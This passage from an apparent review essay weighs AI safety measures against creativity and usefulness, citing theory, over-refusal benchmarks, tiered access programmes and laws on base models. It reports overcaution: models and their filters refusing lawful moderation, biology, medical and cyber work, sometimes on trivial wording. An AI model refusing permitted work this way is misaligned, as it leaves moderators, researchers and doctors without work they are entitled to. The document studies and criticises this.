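*A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI* (Varshney and Varshney, 2023) also argues, on theoretical grounds, that safety and creativity conflict. It defines a creative work as one that is both good and new, and measures novelty by how much the work changes the distribution of existing works, using KL divergence. If a collection has eight metaphors that compare time to a river and two that compare it to a thief, adding another thief metaphor changes the distribution about 14 times as much as adding another river metaphor.

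The paper's entire abstract is "Safety is banal." Its argument concerns systems that combine familiar ideas, for which higher quality on average means lower novelty. The best combinations of quality and novelty form a curve, and everything on or below it is achievable. A safety rule excludes some works, so it shrinks the achievable region and makes creativity harder.

Excluding options can't improve the best one available, but it may leave it unchanged. If the best poem about coffee is harmless, a rule against harmful writing won't exclude it, but the same rule could exclude the best version of a blackmailer's monologue. The paper mentions that people are often more creative under constraints, although it treats this as a separate phenomenon.

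The reasoning applies to any restriction on the output. It counts against a filter as much as against tuning, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Varshney and Varshney are optimistic about practical use because they think few applications need both safety and creativity. Standard business text needs safety, for example, while a model that inspires a poet needs creativity. Public storytelling games are an exception because they need a great deal of both.

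### Whether safety belongs to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology newsletter, 2024) that questions about misuse usually can't be answered by looking at the model alone. Their main example is a phishing email. The text may be an ordinary message about a deadline, while the malicious part is the linked web page, which the model never sees. A developer could therefore prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be placed outside the model, for example in email scanners.

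The argument shows that a model often lacks the context to separate good uses from bad ones, but refusing both may still be sensible. Suppose a share p of some kind of request is harmful, each harmful answer does damage H, and each legitimate answer brings a benefit B. Refusing every such request is worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)B

If one email request in 10,000 is for phishing, refusing all email requests is justified only if each phishing email does about 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary email does good. For sexual images of real people, by contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that refusing all nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, even though a model can't determine whether the person consented.

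They also accept that some content, such as sexual material involving children, is harmful in any context and that models should refuse to produce it. They consider their argument weaker for bias and toxicity, which are among the main problems with base models. A slur in a story about parking is harmful even though nobody is misusing the model. Their essay therefore supports external safeguards but doesn't argue for deploying untuned models.

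Their 2024 judgment that open models add little risk in finding software vulnerabilities needs reassessing. By August 2026, OpenAI was delaying its Astra model after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Astra is a closed model, but open models have been less than a year behind closed ones.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. A reader who agrees with the original essay suggests that people still expect the model itself to be safe because companies that promise human-level intelligence can hardly say that their models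 are unable to work out what a user intends. But even a human copywriter asked to write the same email about a deadline can't tell where its link leads.

### When models refuse lawful work

Safety measures can also stop a model from doing lawful work, or make it do the work badly. This problem is separate from lost variety, since a crime writer who needs only one convincing villain is still affected if the model refuses to write him.

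Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models play 800 fictional characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model looked for lapses in character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the ratings, M is the highest one and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains. The gap between paragons and villains is therefore worth about one extra minor lapse per character. Models often replaced a schemer's manipulation with crude aggression.

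Yi and colleagues suspect that safety tuning causes the drop, but they didn't test base models, and raters' preference for pleasant text could have a similar effect. A shortage of examples is a less likely explanation, because most of the drop occurs with selfish characters, who were slightly more common than paragons in the collection the test was drawn from.

Safety-tuned models sometimes refuse content moderators' requests outright. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine older models to rewrite hateful posts politely. The models either refused or added a lecture to the rewrite about 3% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and the set of posts. Outright refusals alone were rarer. At a combined rate of 10%, a moderator with 10,000 posts would have to rewrite 1,000 of them by hand or edit out the lectures.

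Models differ widely in how often they refuse biology requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stays the same but the target changes. For example, the three targets might be a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

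A model can have a high refusal rate because it judges requests carefully or because it refuses nearly everything. Youden's J, the share of risky requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused, distinguishes the two. A model that refuses 95% of both scores 0, while one that refuses 80% of risky requests and 5% of harmless ones scores 0.75. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better at detecting risky requests. J is an imperfect guide here because refusing a "risky" request may also be a mistake. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might be a treatment for it.

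Weidener and colleagues think the Claude refusals come mainly from the system through which users reach the model rather than its weights. Rewording the system prompt changed the refusal rates of two Claude models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, all but six of the model's responses were blocked, while three comparison models refused nothing. Most were blocked before the model had written anything. On another medical test, 39 of 305 blocked responses already contained substantial clinical reasoning, so the model had been answering when the system stopped it.

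*GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, found a similar problem with cyber safeguards. Four Claude models produced all 3,696 refusals, and 99.4% of these cited restrictions on cyber content. In the last column below, each refusal counts as a wrong answer.

| Model | Items refused | Score on the remaining items | Score on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | 36.8% | 7.3% |
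| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 44.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 36.6% | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 44.9% | 26.3% |

The newer models refused much less often, but they still refused two in five items. The models' scores on the items they did answer aren't fully comparable, because each model answered a different set.

Some refusals seem to depend on trivial details. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), models chose between a sure payoff and a gamble. In one version of the task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure payoff did. The researchers had to leave the model out of their analysis. Its predecessor, Opus 5, never refused. The safety filter outputs no reason for a refusal, so the cause is unknown.

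Refusals of lawful work are a good reason to improve safeguards, but a weaker reason to switch to a base model. Much of the recent over-refusal comes from filters that run separately from the model, and someone making a base model safe would use the same kind of filters. A badly adjusted filter would block a biologist's lawful work with either kind of model.

### Safety rules that change with the customer

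A developer could instead train one model to apply different safety rules for different customers. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) do this in *Controllable Safety Alignment* by putting the rules in the system prompt. Their example rules for a game studio permit blood and dead bodies but forbid severed limbs. When given rules for a publisher in the Arab world and asked for a story about a character who opens a bar, the model wrote about a woman who serves juice, coffee and tea.

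Training pairs each request with several sets of rules, some of which permit the content and some of which forbid it. A judge then scores possible answers, giving a large penalty for forbidden content, a medium one for failing to answer, and a small one for risky but permitted content. The same violent scene can therefore score well under a film studio's rules and badly under a school's. Preference optimisation then trains the model to favour the higher-scoring answers.

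In a human evaluation with 200 requests, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained this way gave helpful answers within the rules 77% of the time and helpful answers that broke the rules 8% of the time. On a larger automatic test, it gave helpful answers within the rules 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the ordinary tuned model that was only given the rules. It also gave helpful answers that broke the rules more often, 5.2% of the time compared with 2.0%. The method reduces needless refusals but increases violations, so a studio that makes games for children would still want a filter.

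Zhang and colleagues propose that the developer review each customer's rules and that end users never be able to change them. This partly addresses the problem of unforeseen use, because someone has to describe the use in advance. The proposal probably doesn't restore variety, since the model goes through preference optimisation again. The main tests don't measure it.

### One model with different safeguards

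Companies already offer models with different levels of restriction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, as two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the previous pair, those safeguards were classifiers that checked each request to Fable 5 for sensitive subjects. If they found one, the system either refused the request or passed it to a less capable model. Mythos 5 had also been through alignment training, although Anthropic didn't design it to be safe for general use. Mythos customers therefore get a tuned model with fewer external restrictions, and its outputs are no closer to a base model's in variety.

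The two products share a model, so comparing their scores gives a rough idea of how much the extra safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic's figures as reported by TechSpot. That difference is small for most programmers. The loss could matter much more to a doctor, judging by Fable 5's results on rare diseases.

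OpenAI began a trial of vetted access in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. Its Daybreak programme now has two tiers for approved security staff. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* recommends that most of them start with Daybreak Blue, which covers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red gives broader access. According to OpenAI's list of models, both tiers get reduced refusals on older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Red gets them on GPT-6.2 Astra, so fewer people get the less restricted version of a more capable model.

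Red also covers specialised models. OpenAI trained one of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find unknown software flaws and to refuse fewer risky requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. The company changed the model as well as the filters around it. Axios says many defenders had been running into high refusal rates, so they needed a model that refused less. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's safety framework covers how capable a model may be, not who gets to use it. The protection therefore depends on how well the company checks applicants and detects stolen accounts.

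Developers also keep helpful-only models for their own tests, because testing a model that refuses dangerous requests doesn't show what an attacker could get by removing its refusals. Helpful-only models can also produce training data. Zhang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with its refusals removed to write some of the answers that their model learned to prefer or avoid. Developers can use helpful-only models for both purposes without giving the public access to them.

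These arrangements vary the safeguards by user, which addresses much of the complaint about refusals. They do little for the poet or the sociologist, because none includes a base model.

### Who can get a base model

Anyone with suitable hardware can download the base versions of many open-weight models, including members of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, though some require the user to accept a licence first. West and Potts ran the 70B Llama base model on four workstation graphics cards by storing each parameter in 8 bits, or one byte, so the weights took up about 70 gigabytes. At the same precision, an 8B model's weights take up about 8 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming card. The 405B model needs about 405 gigabytes, which is more memory than most individuals have.

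Companies that release open weights don't always include the base model. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models only in tuned form, and the developers of the leading commercial models keep the base versions private. A writer who wants a base model therefore usually has to accept a weaker one. Hosting sites can restrict access to models trained for harmful purposes, as WXXI News notes, but ordinary base models aren't trained for such purposes.

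The law currently regulates the release of base models mainly according to their size and purpose. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models whether or not they have been post-trained. Since August 2025, developers who put a new one on the European market have had to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also document the model for regulators and companies that build on it, although most open-source releases are exempt from this duty.

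Stricter duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers have to test them, including with adversarial prompts, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A common estimate of training computation is

6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 7 × 10²³ training operations for the 8B model, 6 × 10²⁴ for the 70B model and 4 × 10²⁵ for the 405B model. By this estimate, only the 405B model is above the European threshold, so the stricter duties would not apply to most of the base models in the research on variety.

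California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers to publish a report when they release such a model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

Neither law specifically requires a developer to train a model to refuse. A company could comply with both and still publish a base model, but if the model were very large, the company would have to show regulators how it had dealt with the serious risks.
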